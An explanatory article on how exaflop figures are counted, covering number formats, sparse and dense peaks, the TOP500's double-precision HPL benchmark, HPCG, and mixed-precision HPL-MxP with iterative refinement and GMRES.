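# Counting exaflops: double-precision LINPACK, mixed-precision benchmarks and AI performance claims

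## What does "exaflop" mean, and why does the number format matter?

An exaflop is a unit of computing speed equal to a billion billion (10^18) arithmetic operations per second on floating-point numbers, the form in which computers hold approximate real numbers. Supercomputing centres, chip makers and lawmakers all count floating-point operations, but not always of the same kind. The TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, reports measured speed in 64-bit arithmetic on an equation-solving test. A newer test, HPL-MxP, measures speed on a similar problem solved mostly in lower precision. Companies announcing AI systems usually quote a theoretical maximum in 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic. The same hardware can have all of these figures, and the largest may be more than a hundred times the smallest.

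### Totals and rates

A FLOP is one floating-point addition or multiplication. Most of the work in both simulation and AI consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running sum. Chips do this in a single step, the fused multiply-add, which by convention counts as two FLOP, as Lemieux and Overton note in *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026). FLOP/s is the number of floating-point operations per second. A teraflop/s is 10^12 FLOP/s, a petaflop/s is 10^15 and an exaflop/s is 10^18.

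The spoken word "flops" can mean a number of operations or a rate (operations per second), and people often confuse the two. A machine's speed is a rate, and multiplying it by the running time gives the total operations in a finished piece of work, such as training an AI model. A machine that sustained one exaflop/s would complete 8.64 × 10^22 FLOP in a day. The chip maker NVIDIA puts the training of a frontier model at "tens to hundreds of yottaflops" in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). Yotta means 10^24, so this is a total of 10^25 FLOP or more. At a sustained exaflop/s, 10^25 FLOP takes about 116 days and 10^26 a little over three years. Misreading the total as a rate would imply a computer at least ten million times faster than an exaflop/s machine.

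### How a chip stores a number

Floating point is scientific notation in binary. Each number has a sign, an exponent that fixes its scale, and a significand (also called the mantissa) that holds its digits:

value = ± (1.b₁b₂…bₘ)₂ × 2^E

The number 6.5, for example, is 1.101 in binary (1.625) times 2². The leading digit of a binary number in this form is always 1, so the chip doesn't store it, and a format with m stored significand bits has p = m + 1 bits of precision, or roughly 0.3 × p decimal digits. Adding exponent bits widens the format's range, while adding significand bits puts the representable numbers closer together. In the 8-bit format called E4M3, the next number above 6.5 is 7, so a chip rounding to E4M3 turns 6.7 into 6.5. In 32-bit FP32, the next number above 6.5 is less than a millionth away.

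The table below draws on *Mixed-precision numerics in scientific applications* (Kashi, Lu and colleagues, 2024) for the wider formats and *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) for the 8-bit ones. The last column gives the smallest and largest magnitudes that each format can represent at full precision.

| Format | Bits: sign / exponent / stored significand | Decimal digits (approx.) | Range |
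|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 (double precision) | 1 / 11 / 52 | 16 | 10^−308 to 10^308 |
| FP32 (single precision) | 1 / 8 / 23 | 7 | 10^−38 to 10^38 |
| BF16 | 1 / 8 / 7 | 2–3 | 10^−38 to 10^38 |
| FP16 (half precision) | 1 / 5 / 10 | 3 | 0.00006 to 65,504 |
| FP8, E5M2 version | 1 / 5 / 2 | 1 | 0.00006 to 57,344 |
| FP8, E4M3 version | 1 / 4 / 3 | 1 | 0.016 to 448 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1 / 2 / 1 | under 1 | 1 to 6 |

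BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits but divide them differently between exponent and significand. Google designed BF16 to keep the full range of FP32 with fewer significant digits, because its engineers had found neural networks far more sensitive to the size of the exponent than to that of the significand (Wang and Kanwar, *BFloat16*, 2019). FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with either sign. A neural network's numbers don't fit those values directly, so software first multiplies small blocks of them by a shared scale factor. In NVFP4, NVIDIA's version, every sixteen values share an 8-bit factor, which brings storage to about 4.5 bits per value.

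### Why narrower numbers run faster

As in long multiplication, a binary multiplier multiplies every bit of one significand by every bit of the other and adds up the results, so its area grows roughly with the square of the number of significand bits. An FP64 multiplier needs a grid of 53 × 53 bit products, or 2,809. FP32 needs 576, FP16 121 and BF16 64. E4M3 needs 16, as in the 4 × 4 baseline multiplier in *The AetherFloat Family* (2026). In Wang and Kanwar's figures for real silicon, which fit this rule well, a BF16 multiplier takes about half the area of an FP16 one and an eighth of the area of an FP32 one.

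The whole chip doesn't speed up by the same factor, because a multiply-add unit also has to line up exponents, add and round. In *TransDot*, a 2026 design for a reconfigurable arithmetic unit, the multiplier occupies about a third of the area. The unit performs two FP16, four FP8 or eight FP4 multiply-adds at a time, so the number of operations doubles each time the width halves. Lemieux and Overton point out that in the narrowest formats, multiplication now takes so few resources that addition uses most of the total.

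Moving numbers also takes time and energy, often more than the arithmetic does. Lemieux and Overton reproduce figures for 7-nanometre chips in which an FP32 multiplication uses 1,310 femtojoules, a BF16 multiplication uses 210, and one 64-bit fetch from a common type of off-chip memory uses 350,000. That fetch delivers one FP64 number, four 16-bit numbers or sixteen FP4 numbers. Programs that spend their time waiting for memory therefore also gain from narrower formats, but only in proportion to the reduction in width, so going from FP64 to FP32 can at most double their speed.

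### Matrix units and skipped zeros

For decades, the speed gap between formats stayed small. Older processors ran FP32 about twice as fast as FP64 whatever the program, according to Kashi and colleagues. Matrix units, which NVIDIA introduced in 2017 as tensor cores, widened the gap. An ordinary (vector) unit handles individual numbers, while a matrix unit multiplies small blocks of a matrix at once. Multiplying two 4 × 4 blocks takes 64 multiply-adds, or 128 FLOP, on only 32 input numbers, so the chip uses each number it fetches four times and needs far fewer instructions per operation.

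The number format quoted with a matrix unit's advertised speed is the format of the numbers being multiplied. The unit usually adds the products in a wider format, often FP32. An "FP8 exaflop/s" therefore refers to 8-bit multiplications whose products are added at higher precision.

Since 2020 NVIDIA's matrix units have also had a mode that skips zeros. In one of the two matrices, at least two of every four consecutive values must be zero. The chip stores only the other two values and their positions, and multiplies them by the matching entries from the second matrix. This halves the time per group, but the vendor counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had done them. The resulting "sparse" peak is double the "dense" peak, at which the chip performs every operation. *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports speed-ups close to two for large matrix products, so networks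 whose weights fit the pattern do run faster. But the weights have to be forced into the pattern, which is awkward during training. *Compression Trinity* (2026) explains that the zeros must lie along the direction in which the hardware sums, and the backward pass of training uses the same matrices transposed.

### One chip, many speeds

The H100, which NVIDIA announced in 2022, shows how the effects of these choices multiply. The figures below are for the SXM version and come from NVIDIA's February 2023 data sheet. For the starred matrix formats, NVIDIA lists only the sparse peak, so the dense figures below are half of that, following the data sheet's footnote. TF32 is a shortened, 19-bit version of FP32. The last column is calculated by division.

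| Unit and format | Dense peak, teraflop/s | Sparse peak, teraflop/s | H100s needed for one peak exaflop/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 vector | 34 | – | 29,400 |
| FP64 matrix | 67 | – | 14,900 |
| FP32 vector | 67 | – | 14,900 |
| TF32 matrix | 495 | 989 | 2,020 dense, 1,010 sparse |
| FP16 or BF16 matrix | 990 | 1,979 | 1,010 dense, 505 sparse |
| FP8 matrix | 1,979 | 3,958 | 505 dense, 253 sparse |

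From the top of the table to the bottom, the same chip's peak rate rises by a factor of 116. The figure 1,979 appears twice, once as a sparse 16-bit peak and once as a dense 8-bit peak, so even a reader who knows the chip can't tell from the number alone which one a press release means. When NVIDIA (2022) presented the chip, it described a cluster of 256 H100s as supplying "one exaFLOP of FP8 sparse AI compute". That description is accurate if "exaFLOP" is read as exaflop per second, but the peak of those 256 chips in FP64 is about 0.017 exaflop/s.

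The speed ratio between two formats depends on how much silicon the chip's designers gave each one, so it can't be calculated from their widths alone. Recent designs have given less to FP64. On the H100, going from FP16 to FP8 doubles the matrix speed, while going from FP64 to FP16, a quarter of the width, raises it about fifteenfold. FP4 runs at twice the FP8 rate on NVIDIA's GB200 chips and three times the FP8 rate on the GB300. For the later Rubin generation, *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (2026) cites dense peaks of 17.5 petaflop/s in FP8 and 4.0 in 16-bit formats, a ratio of more than four.

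### Who can use the fast formats

Rounding limits which programs can use the formats in the lower rows of the table. Suppose a program counts by repeatedly adding 1 in FP16. The count stops at 2,048 because FP16 cannot represent 2,049, so the sum rounds back down. In FP32 the count stops at about 17 million, and in FP64 at about 9 × 10^15. A physical simulation does many sums like this, adding small changes to large quantities over very many steps, and each step starts from the rounded result of the one before.

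That is the main reason simulation usually runs in FP64. In *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (2024), Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues say most simulations in molecular dynamics, computational mechanics and fluid dynamics depend on it. The preference is also partly a habit from when FP64 needed only twice the computing resources of FP32 and made it easy to get a robust answer. Kashi and colleagues describe tests of a widely used fluid-dynamics program in which FP32 was good enough for most smooth flows but sometimes hampered the equation solver in turbulent ones. With another method of simulating fluids, researchers found almost no difference in accuracy between FP32 and FP64.

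Training a neural network can tolerate more rounding error. Nearly all of the work is matrix multiplication, and the result depends on patterns across a lot of data, so a small error in any one number matters little. Micikevicius and colleagues trained language models of up to 175 billion parameters with the inputs to their matrix multiplications rounded to FP8. Three-quarters of the way through training, the largest had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 6.68, against 6.65 for the BF16 version. Lemieux and Overton list DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 among the models since trained in FP8.

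NVIDIA has trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) in NVFP4, a 4-bit format. The model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, while an otherwise identical model trained in FP8 scored 62.62%. But the engineers kept 16% of the network's linear layers in BF16, because training broke down when they put all of them in FP4. They also left the attention components in BF16 or FP32. They kept the main copy of the weights in FP32 because training changes each weight by tiny amounts, and a narrow format would round many of those changes away, as in the counting example.

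### Peak and measured speed

Every figure in the H100 table is a theoretical peak, calculated rather than measured. The chip has 16,896 FP32 vector units, each of which can finish one multiply-add, or two FLOP, per clock cycle. At just under two billion cycles a second, the peak is 67 teraflop/s. A real program reaches it only if every unit has its inputs ready on every cycle.

Memory speed usually keeps a chip below its peak rate. The H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory, can read or write 4.8 terabytes per second, while its dense FP16 peak is 989 teraflop/s. To reach that peak, it must perform about 400 operations for every 16-bit number it fetches. Multiplying two large n × n matrices allows this because it takes 2n³ FLOP but involves only 3n² numbers. Adding two long lists of FP64 numbers, however, moves 24 bytes per addition, which limits the H200 to about 0.2 teraflop/s, less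 than 1% of its FP64 vector peak.

Utilisation is the share of the peak that a workload achieves, and it varies even among programs that suit the hardware. Dongarra and colleagues timed an FP64 equation solver on a large system of equations. It reached 16.9 teraflop/s, or 87% of the FP64 matrix peak, on NVIDIA's A100, the generation before the H100. It reached 42.6 teraflop/s on the H200, but this was only 64% of that chip's peak. The drop is probably due in part to memory speed, which grew 2.4-fold between the two chips while the FP64 peak grew 3.4-fold. They also made a preliminary run of HPL, the test behind the TOP500, on the newer B200 and measured 34.5 teraflop/s against a peak of 40.

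## What does the TOP500's LINPACK figure measure?

The TOP500 ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve one very large set of linear equations in FP64. The standard program for this is HPL (High-Performance LINPACK). It fills an n × n matrix A and a column b with random numbers, then solves Ax = b for the n unknowns x, whose values have no use outside the benchmark. The matrix is dense, so practically every equation involves every unknown.

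The benchmark dates from 1979, when the manual for LINPACK, a library of routines for solving equations, included timings on 23 computers so that users could estimate how long their own problems would take. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the benchmark as "in some sense, an accident". The 1979 problem had 100 unknowns, while the one solved by LineShine, the Chinese machine now at the top of the list, had 37.6 million.

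### How HPL solves the equations

HPL uses the elimination method taught in schools. For the pair x + 3y = 10 and 4x + 2y = 10, it puts the equation with the larger x coefficient first and subtracts a quarter of it from the other. That removes x and leaves 2.5y = 7.5, so y = 3. Substituting this into 4x + 2y = 10 gives x = 1.

Reordering the equations like this is called partial pivoting. It keeps every multiplier (here, one quarter) at 1 or below. If the program divided by a very small coefficient instead, the multiplier would be huge and rounding would lose the digits of the other numbers. The benchmark's matrices are random, so reordering is unavoidable. Storing the multipliers in one matrix, L, and the reduced equations in another, U, gives the LU factorisation, where A = LU apart from the order of the rows.

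A supercomputer has to share this work among thousands of processors. HPL cuts the matrix into square blocks and assigns them in rotation to a grid of processes, which keeps every process busy until near the end. It then works through the matrix from left to right in panels, each a few hundred columns wide. *Optimizing High-Performance Linpack for Exascale Accelerated Architectures* (Chalmers, Kurzak and colleagues, 2023) describes four phases for each panel. The paper's code is the basis of the code that Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, ran to pass one exaflop/s in 2022.

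1. Panel factorisation: the processes that hold the panel eliminate its columns one by one. For every column they must compare entries to find the largest, which costs a round of messages each time.
2. Broadcast: those processes send the finished panel to the others in their rows of the grid.
3. Row swaps: all the processes exchange rows, so that the rest of the matrix follows the order chosen in the panel.
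4. Trailing matrix update: each process multiplies the panel's multipliers by the newly finished rows and subtracts the product from everything below and to the right.

The fourth phase, the update, is a matrix multiplication that contains nearly all of the arithmetic. The other three phases mostly move data or wait for it, so a good implementation runs them at the same time as the update. On Frontier, the GPUs update the next panel's columns first and send them to the CPUs, which factorise that panel while the GPUs finish the rest of the update.

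Each cycle leaves a smaller matrix. Aurora, a machine at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, went through about 75,000 cycles in its record run. Once no columns remain, back-substitution finds the last unknown, then uses it to find the one before, and so on back to the first.

Then HPL checks the answer. The factorisation has overwritten A, so the program regenerates the original numbers and computes a scaled residual:

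scaled residual = ‖Ax − b‖ / (ε × n × (‖A‖ ‖x‖ + ‖b‖))

The top line measures how far the computed x is from satisfying the equations. The double bars denote size, meaning the largest entry of a column or the largest row sum of a matrix. The constant ε is the FP64 rounding error, 2^−53 or about 10^−16. According to Netlib's *HPL Algorithm*, the program's documentation, the answer counts as correct if the result is below a threshold of about 1, which means accumulated FP64 rounding could explain the error. An answer with only FP32 accuracy would give a result far above the threshold.

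### From an operation count to a speed

When m rows remain below the current one, eliminating a column takes about m² multiply-adds, or 2m² FLOP. Adding this up over all the columns gives the total:

2 × (1² + 2² + … + (n − 1)²) ≈ (2/3)n³

Back-substitution and the other steps add only a term proportional to n², which is negligible when n is in the millions. The measured speed, Rmax, follows directly. Goto, Ibeid and colleagues (2026), in *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora*, give it as:

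Rmax = ((2/3)n³ + O(n²)) / running time

HPL calculates a machine's speed by dividing an operation count by the measured run time. The count comes from a formula. HPL credits a site that solves a problem of size n with (2/3)n³ operations, regardless of how many the chips actually perform.

Sites may choose the matrix size, n, and a larger n nearly always gives a higher score. The arithmetic in each cycle grows with the square of the remaining matrix size, while the data that processes must exchange grows only in proportion to it. Goto and colleagues timed the phases of Aurora's run and found that matrix multiplication dominated at first, but row swaps took longer once the remaining matrix had shrunk enough. The machine's speed dropped at that crossover. This slow ending matters less in a large problem. The first half of the columns accounts for seven-eighths of the operations. The Earth Simulator,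 a Japanese machine that led the list from 2002 to 2004, reached 35.6 teraflop/s with about a million unknowns but only half that with 265,000. The organisers advise using the largest matrix that fits in memory and suggest filling 80% of the memory as a rule of thumb.

The list also prints Rpeak, the theoretical FP64 peak. For LineShine, this is 13,789,440 cores × 1.55 billion cycles per second × 128 FLOP per cycle, or 2.736 exaflop/s. Rmax divided by Rpeak is the machine's efficiency on HPL, a form of utilisation. The ratio is approximate because the organisers calculate Rpeak from the advertised clock speed, and some processors run faster than that part of the time.

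### LineShine's run

LineShine is at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen. Jack Dongarra, who created the LINPACK benchmark and collects the results for the TOP500, described the machine in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026) when it joined the list. He reports 22,680 nodes, each with two 304-core LX2 processors. The processors are a custom Chinese design using the Arm instruction set, but Dongarra does not name their manufacturer or fabrication process. LineShine has no GPUs, and its matrix units are inside the CPU cores. The other four machines above one exaflop/s on the list all rely on GPUs for most of their arithmetic.

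For the HPL run, n was 37,647,359. The rest follows from the formulas:

- Operations: (2/3) × 37,647,359³ ≈ 3.56 × 10^22 FLOP.
- Time: 3.56 × 10^22 FLOP at 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s takes about 16,200 seconds, or four and a half hours.
- Matrix: 37,647,359² entries of 8 bytes each take up about 11.3 petabytes.

The matrix filled about 87% of the machine's 13 petabytes of memory. Only about 1.5 petabytes of that is fast memory stacked in the same package as the processor, so most of the matrix had to be stored in ordinary memory. LineShine still reached 80% of its peak because matrix multiplication reuses each number many times. The official power figure is 42.2 megawatts, which over four and a half hours comes to about 190 megawatt-hours.

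### What the rules forbid, and why

Sites may rewrite HPL or replace it with their own code, but they can't change the method. The submission rules of TOP500 (2026) require LU factorisation with partial pivoting and (2/3)n³ + O(n²) operations in FP64. They exclude fast matrix multiplication, solving in lower precision and then refining the answer, and emulating floating-point arithmetic with integers.

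The first of these bans keeps the operation count accurate. To multiply two matrices cut into 2 × 2 blocks, the ordinary method needs eight block multiplications. Strassen's algorithm, the best-known fast method, needs seven and some extra additions, and it can be applied again inside each block. A machine using it would finish sooner, but its score would still be calculated from the full (2/3)n³ operations. Ignoring the additions, one level of Strassen would inflate the score by up to 14% and three levels by nearly 50%. On a machine as efficient as LineShine, three levels could push the "measured" speed above the theoretical peak. The organisers also put the numerical error of Strassen's method at 10 to 100 times that of ordinary multiplication.

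The ban on refinement is there to keep the calculation in FP64. Without it, a program could do the whole factorisation in FP16 and then improve the rough answer with a few FP64 corrections. It would perform about as many operations as HPL, but most of them would run at the much faster FP16 rate. The residual test wouldn't detect this, because it checks only the final x, which refinement can make as accurate as an FP64 solution. So the organisers have to regulate the method as well as the result. HPL-MxP allows this approach, and LineShine scores 7.92 exaflop/s on it.

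The machine must also be a general-purpose system that stays in service for an extended period, and the organisers can disqualify any system built mainly to win a high rank. They cross-check entries against other sources and contact a random sample of sites, but otherwise rely on what the sites report.

### The November 2026 list

LineShine entered the TOP500 in June 2026, displacing El Capitan from first place, and kept the top spot in November. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reported that the November list had only 27 new systems, the fewest in the TOP500's history. Because the top ten stayed the same, the Rpeak figures below come from the official table in TOP500's *June 2026* (2026). The last column comes from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), which lists scores on a different test.

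| Rank | Machine | Rmax, measured FP64 exaflop/s | Rpeak, FP64 exaflop/s | Efficiency | HPCG, measured FP64 petaflop/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LineShine (China) | 2.198 | 2.736 | 80% | 22.00 |
| 2 | El Capitan (US) | 1.809 | 2.821 | 64% | 17.41 |
| 3 | Frontier (US) | 1.353 | 2.056 | 66% | 14.05 |
| 4 | Aurora (US) | 1.012 | 1.980 | 51% | 5.61 |
| 5 | JUPITER Booster (Germany) | 1.000 | 1.226 | 82% | none submitted |

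These five account for well over a third of the list's total, which ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) gives as 19.57 exaflop/s. The machine in 500th place reaches 2.857 petaflop/s, less than 1/700 of LineShine's speed.

Ranking by theoretical peak (Rpeak) would put El Capitan first and make Aurora look 61% faster than JUPITER, when the measured gap is about 1%. Aurora's low efficiency is partly due to how the peak is defined. Goto and colleagues point out that Rpeak includes the FP64 capacity of Aurora's CPUs, which their code reserves for factorising panels and coordinating the GPUs.

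### A test that gives 1% of the score

The organisers have never presented Rmax as a general measure of speed. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* says that Rmax does not reflect a system's overall performance, "as no single number ever can". HPL suits modern chips unusually well. With panels 384 columns wide, as on Aurora, each number in the trailing matrix is used in 768 operations per update, which leaves plenty of time to fetch the next one from memory.

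Many simulations have no such reuse. A program that models heat or airflow divides space into small cells, and each cell interacts only with its neighbours. The resulting matrix is sparse, meaning nearly all its entries are zero. In *Toward a New Metric for Ranking High Performance Computing Systems*, Heroux and Dongarra (2013) argued that HPL had become "increasingly unreliable as a true measure of system performance" for a growing set of scientific and engineering programs. They proposed a second benchmark for this kind of work, the High-Performance Conjugate Gradient test (HPCG).

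HPCG also solves equations, but it starts from a guess and improves it in repeated passes. Each pass multiplies the sparse matrix by a column of numbers, adds up products across the machine and smooths out errors between neighbouring cells. The chip uses each matrix entry for one multiply-add before moving to the next. HPCG Benchmark's *HPCG, HPL, STREAMS* explains that arithmetic and memory traffic both grow in proportion to the problem size, so memory bandwidth strongly affects the result.

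LineShine also leads the HPCG ranking, at 22.00 petaflop/s, but that is 1% of its HPL speed. Its processors can each read about 4 terabytes per second from their fastest memory, or roughly 180 petabytes per second in total. That allows about 8 bytes, a single FP64 number, for each HPCG operation, so a higher score would need more bandwidth or less memory traffic, and faster FP64 units would barely help.

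The machines also rank differently on HPCG. Fugaku, a Japanese machine in ninth place on the TOP500, comes third on HPCG at 16.00 petaflop/s, which is 3.6% of its Rmax. HPC7, an Italian system owned by the energy company Eni, scores higher than Aurora on HPCG, although its HPL speed is little more than half of Aurora's. The TOP500 order is therefore a poor guide for a laboratory whose programs resemble HPCG.

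Some real programs run at about the HPCG level. Dongarra reports that a whole-brain simulation with 86 billion neurons reached 24.44 petaflop/s on 18,432 of LineShine's nodes, about 1.1% of those nodes' FP64 peak. But LineShine's software can reorganise some simulation and AI calculations into matrix multiplications, for which Dongarra reports more than 40% utilisation of the matrix units. How far below Rmax a program falls depends mainly on how often it can reuse each number it fetches, so neither benchmark can be used to predict the speed of a program it doesn't resemble.

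### Machines that never took the test

The TOP500 includes only machines whose owners submit a result. Preparing one takes effort, and the run occupies nearly the whole machine for hours. Aurora's team made no full-system submissions after November 2024, when the machine entered regular service and its time went to research.

A company that rents out its computers or trains AI models on them has even less reason to interrupt that work for a test of FP64 equation-solving. A few still take part, including Microsoft, whose Eagle cloud system uses H100s and ranks seventh with 0.561 exaflop/s, 66% of its peak. At the same efficiency, a cluster of 50,000 H100s would score about 2.2 exaflop/s, roughly the same as LineShine. Newer AI chips such as the B200 add less to a cluster's score because they have less FP64 capacity than the H100.

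The amount of computing power the list misses is hard to establish. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) catalogues AI supercomputers from public information, but by its own estimate it covers only 10–20% of them, and it probably covers company systems much less well than government ones. It includes about half of Meta's AI computing power and none of Apple's. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers*, links the TOP500's record low in new systems to AI data centres taking up the available hardware. If that is right, the list is missing a growing share of the world's computing power.

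Chinese machines led the list as recently as 2017, but according to Jon Peddie Research (2026), China submitted no LINPACK result between 2019 and LineShine's debut. It now has 18 systems on the list against 163 for the United States, but these counts include only the systems each country chose to enter. Fortune (2026) describes the top five as the only "publicly verified" machines of their class. At least one other Chinese system may belong in that class. A group that trained scientific AI models on LineShine also used the 5,632-node China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes that machine as exascale, but it isn't among the five TOP500 machines above one exaflop/s.

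### Why the organisers keep LINPACK

In TOP500's *About*, the organisers accept much of the criticism. They write that no realistic application comes closer to a machine's peak performance than LINPACK does, and that politicians wrongly treat a TOP500 rank as valid for every purpose. They advise computing centres to choose machines by testing their own programs. They defend LINPACK by arguing that any other single benchmark would be just as specialised and harder to run on every system.

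The main advantage of the LINPACK figure is that it can be compared across decades, because the TOP500 has used the same kind of problem and the same operation count since 1993. That year's fastest machine in the LINPACK records, a Fujitsu system with 140 processors, solved 31,920 equations at 124.5 gigaflop/s. LineShine is about 17.7 million times as fast by the same formula. No comparable series exists for the peak figures in AI announcements, where the number format has changed several times in a decade.

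A full run also shows that the machine works. According to Chalmers and colleagues, HPL strains the arithmetic units and the network for long periods while drawing nearly the maximum power the system can use. The organisers have seen many new systems fail to complete it because they weren't stable enough, which is why they reject suggestions to rank by theoretical peak. Before June 2026, LineShine's speed of two exaflop/s was only a claim, and Jon Peddie Research had cautioned that it needed independent validation. The HPL run then measured 2.198 exaflop/s.

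## How does the mixed-precision benchmark reach a double-precision answer?

HPL-MxP, like HPL, requires an FP64-accurate solution to a large dense system Ax = b. Unlike the TOP500, it allows the program to factorise A in low precision (usually 16-bit) and then correct the solution in FP64. For each correction, the program calculates in FP64 how far the current answer is from satisfying the equations, then uses the low-precision factors to estimate what to add. This method is called iterative refinement.

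### Refining a single number

Suppose we want to solve 3x = 1 and can store the inverse of 3 to only two digits, as 0.33. Multiplying 1 by the stored inverse gives a first answer of 0.33. We then repeatedly compute the residual, 1 − 3x, and multiply it by 0.33 to get a correction to x.

| Pass | Current x | Residual, 1 − 3x | Correction | New x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.3333 |
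| 2 | 0.3333 | 0.0001 | 0.000033 | 0.333333 |
| 3 | 0.333333 | 0.000001 | 0.00000033 | 0.33333333 |

Each pass adds two correct digits to the answer, although the stored inverse of 0.33 stays the same. If x is too small by e, the residual is 3e and the correction is 0.33 × 3e = 0.99e, which removes 99% of the error. A less accurate inverse of 0.3 would remove 90% per pass, adding one digit. The method fails if the inverse is too inaccurate. With an inverse of 0.7, the correction would be 2.1e, which overshoots by 1.1e, so the error would grow by 10% each pass.

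The residual does have to be computed in high precision. In the second pass, 3 × 0.3333 is 0.9999. Rounded to two digits, that would be 1.0, so the residual would be zero and the refinement would stop with x still wrong in the fifth digit. Subtracting two nearly equal numbers cancels the digits they share, and the remaining digits hold the information about the error.

### The same loop with millions of unknowns

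For a system of equations, the low-precision factors L and U take the place of 0.33:

1. Factorise A ≈ LU in low precision and solve LUx = b for a rough x.
2. Compute the residual r = b − Ax in FP64, using the original matrix.
3. Solve LUd = r for the correction d.
4. Add d to x, and go back to step 2 unless the residual is already small enough.

The factorisation takes about (2/3)n³ FLOP, as in HPL. Each refinement pass takes 4n² FLOP, half to multiply A by x and half to solve with L and U, so the factorisation takes as much arithmetic as n/6 passes. In Aurora's best HPL-MxP run, Goto and colleagues used n = 57,693,696, which makes one pass about a ten-millionth of the work. The passes take up a larger share of the time than of the arithmetic, because they do little arithmetic on each number they fetch. According to Dongarra and Luszczek's *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (2025), the whole machine also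 has to synchronise repeatedly during refinement, which can make this phase relatively long.

The factorisation doesn't have to use 16-bit arithmetic throughout. In Dongarra and Luszczek's example scheme, the program factorises each panel in 32-bit arithmetic, then updates the rest of the matrix by multiplying 16-bit numbers and adding the products in 32 bits. The 32-bit sums matter because an entry near the bottom right corner of the matrix goes through millions of small subtractions. A 16-bit running total would lose many of them to rounding, like the FP16 counter that sticks at 2,048. Kashi and colleagues describe a version that goes further, keeping only the small blocks on the diagonal in FP32. It uses FP16 for the blocks below and beside them, including the messages that carry those blocks between processors.

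Aurora's code stores the matrix in BF16, which takes a quarter of the space of FP64. This let the engineers double the matrix dimension n compared with their HPL run and use blocks 1,536 columns wide instead of 384. The GPUs do the factorisation and the CPUs do the FP64 refinement. In FP64, the matrix would fill 26.6 petabytes, more than the nodes they used had in total, so the program presumably regenerates the original entries whenever it needs them to compute a residual.

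### When refinement converges

Low-precision factors can be too rough to refine from, and whether they are depends on the matrix. Take the pair

x + y = 2
x + 1.003y = 2.003

The solution is x = 1, y = 1. If the last number changes from 2.003 to 2.006, the solution jumps to x = 0, y = 2. A change of 0.15% in one number has moved both unknowns by 1. The condition number measures this sensitivity:

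κ(A) = ‖A‖ × ‖A⁻¹‖

The condition number, κ, limits the ratio of the relative change in the answer to the relative change in the right-hand side. If we measure a matrix's size by its largest row sum, κ here is 2.003 × 668, or about 1,340. The lowest possible value is 1.

Rounding the matrix to a narrow format also changes the data. FP16 stores 1.003 as about 1.00293. Factors computed from that number first give y = 1.024, which refinement improves to 0.9994 and then 1.00001, removing about 98% of the error per pass. In BF16 the next value above 1 is 1.0078, so 1.003 rounds to 1. The left sides of the two equations become identical, so elimination ends with a division by zero and gives no rough answer to refine.

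The classical requirement is

κ(A) × u_f < 1

where u_f is the largest relative error from rounding to the format of the factorisation. It is 2^−11 (about 0.0005) for FP16 and 2^−8 (about 0.004) for BF16. In the example the product is 0.65 for FP16 and 5.2 for BF16, which matches what happened.

The requirement comes from how the error shrinks. Carson and Higham (2017), in *Accelerating the Solution of Linear Systems by Iterative Refinement in Three Precisions*, prove that each pass multiplies the error by roughly κ(A) × u_f, times a term that depends on the matrix's size and how much its entries grow during elimination. They put the practical limit for plain refinement at a condition number of about 10^4 with FP16 factors and 10^8 with FP32 factors.

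The proof can't guarantee convergence for a run on the scale of Aurora's. The extra term includes 3n, which for tens of millions of unknowns makes the bound far greater than 1 for any matrix factorised in 16 bits. But the bound covers the worst case, in which all the rounding errors add up in the same direction. In practice the errors largely cancel, and 32-bit sums make them smaller.

Carson and Higham also show that the precision of the correction step determines how fast the error shrinks, while the precision of the residual and of the stored x determines how small the error can get. A program can therefore start from FP16 factors and still finish with an FP64 answer.

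### Getting more from rough factors

Refinement can handle much more sensitive matrices if the program solves for each correction more carefully. HPL-MxP recommends a method called GMRES (generalised minimal residual) for this. It uses the rough factors to turn the correction equation, Ad = r, into an easier one:

U⁻¹L⁻¹A d = U⁻¹L⁻¹r

If the factors were exact, U⁻¹L⁻¹A would be the identity matrix and the right side of the equation would already be the correction. Even with rough factors, U⁻¹L⁻¹A is usually much closer to the identity than A is, so its condition number is lower. Simplifying an equation this way is called preconditioning.

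GMRES starts with the vector on the right side and repeatedly multiplies it by the preconditioned matrix, which produces a growing set of vectors. After each multiplication, it finds the combination of those vectors that comes closest to satisfying the equation. It never has to construct the preconditioned matrix, because it can multiply by A and then solve with L and U. GMRES checks its corrections against the true matrix, so it can compensate for errors in the rough factors that plain refinement would carry into its corrections.

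Carson and Higham tried both methods on a system of 100 equations with a condition number of 2 × 10^10, using FP32 factors. Plain refinement didn't converge, even when they computed the residuals in 128-bit arithmetic. With GMRES, the error fell to the level of FP64 rounding after two corrections, which took five GMRES iterations in total. Preconditioning had reduced the condition number to about 17,000. Their theoretical limits for reaching an FP64 answer are:

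| Factorisation | Correction method | Largest condition number |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | Plain refinement | 10^4 |
| FP32 | Plain refinement | 10^8 |
| FP16 | GMRES | 10^12 for an accurate x, 10^16 for a small residual |
| FP32 | GMRES | 10^16 |

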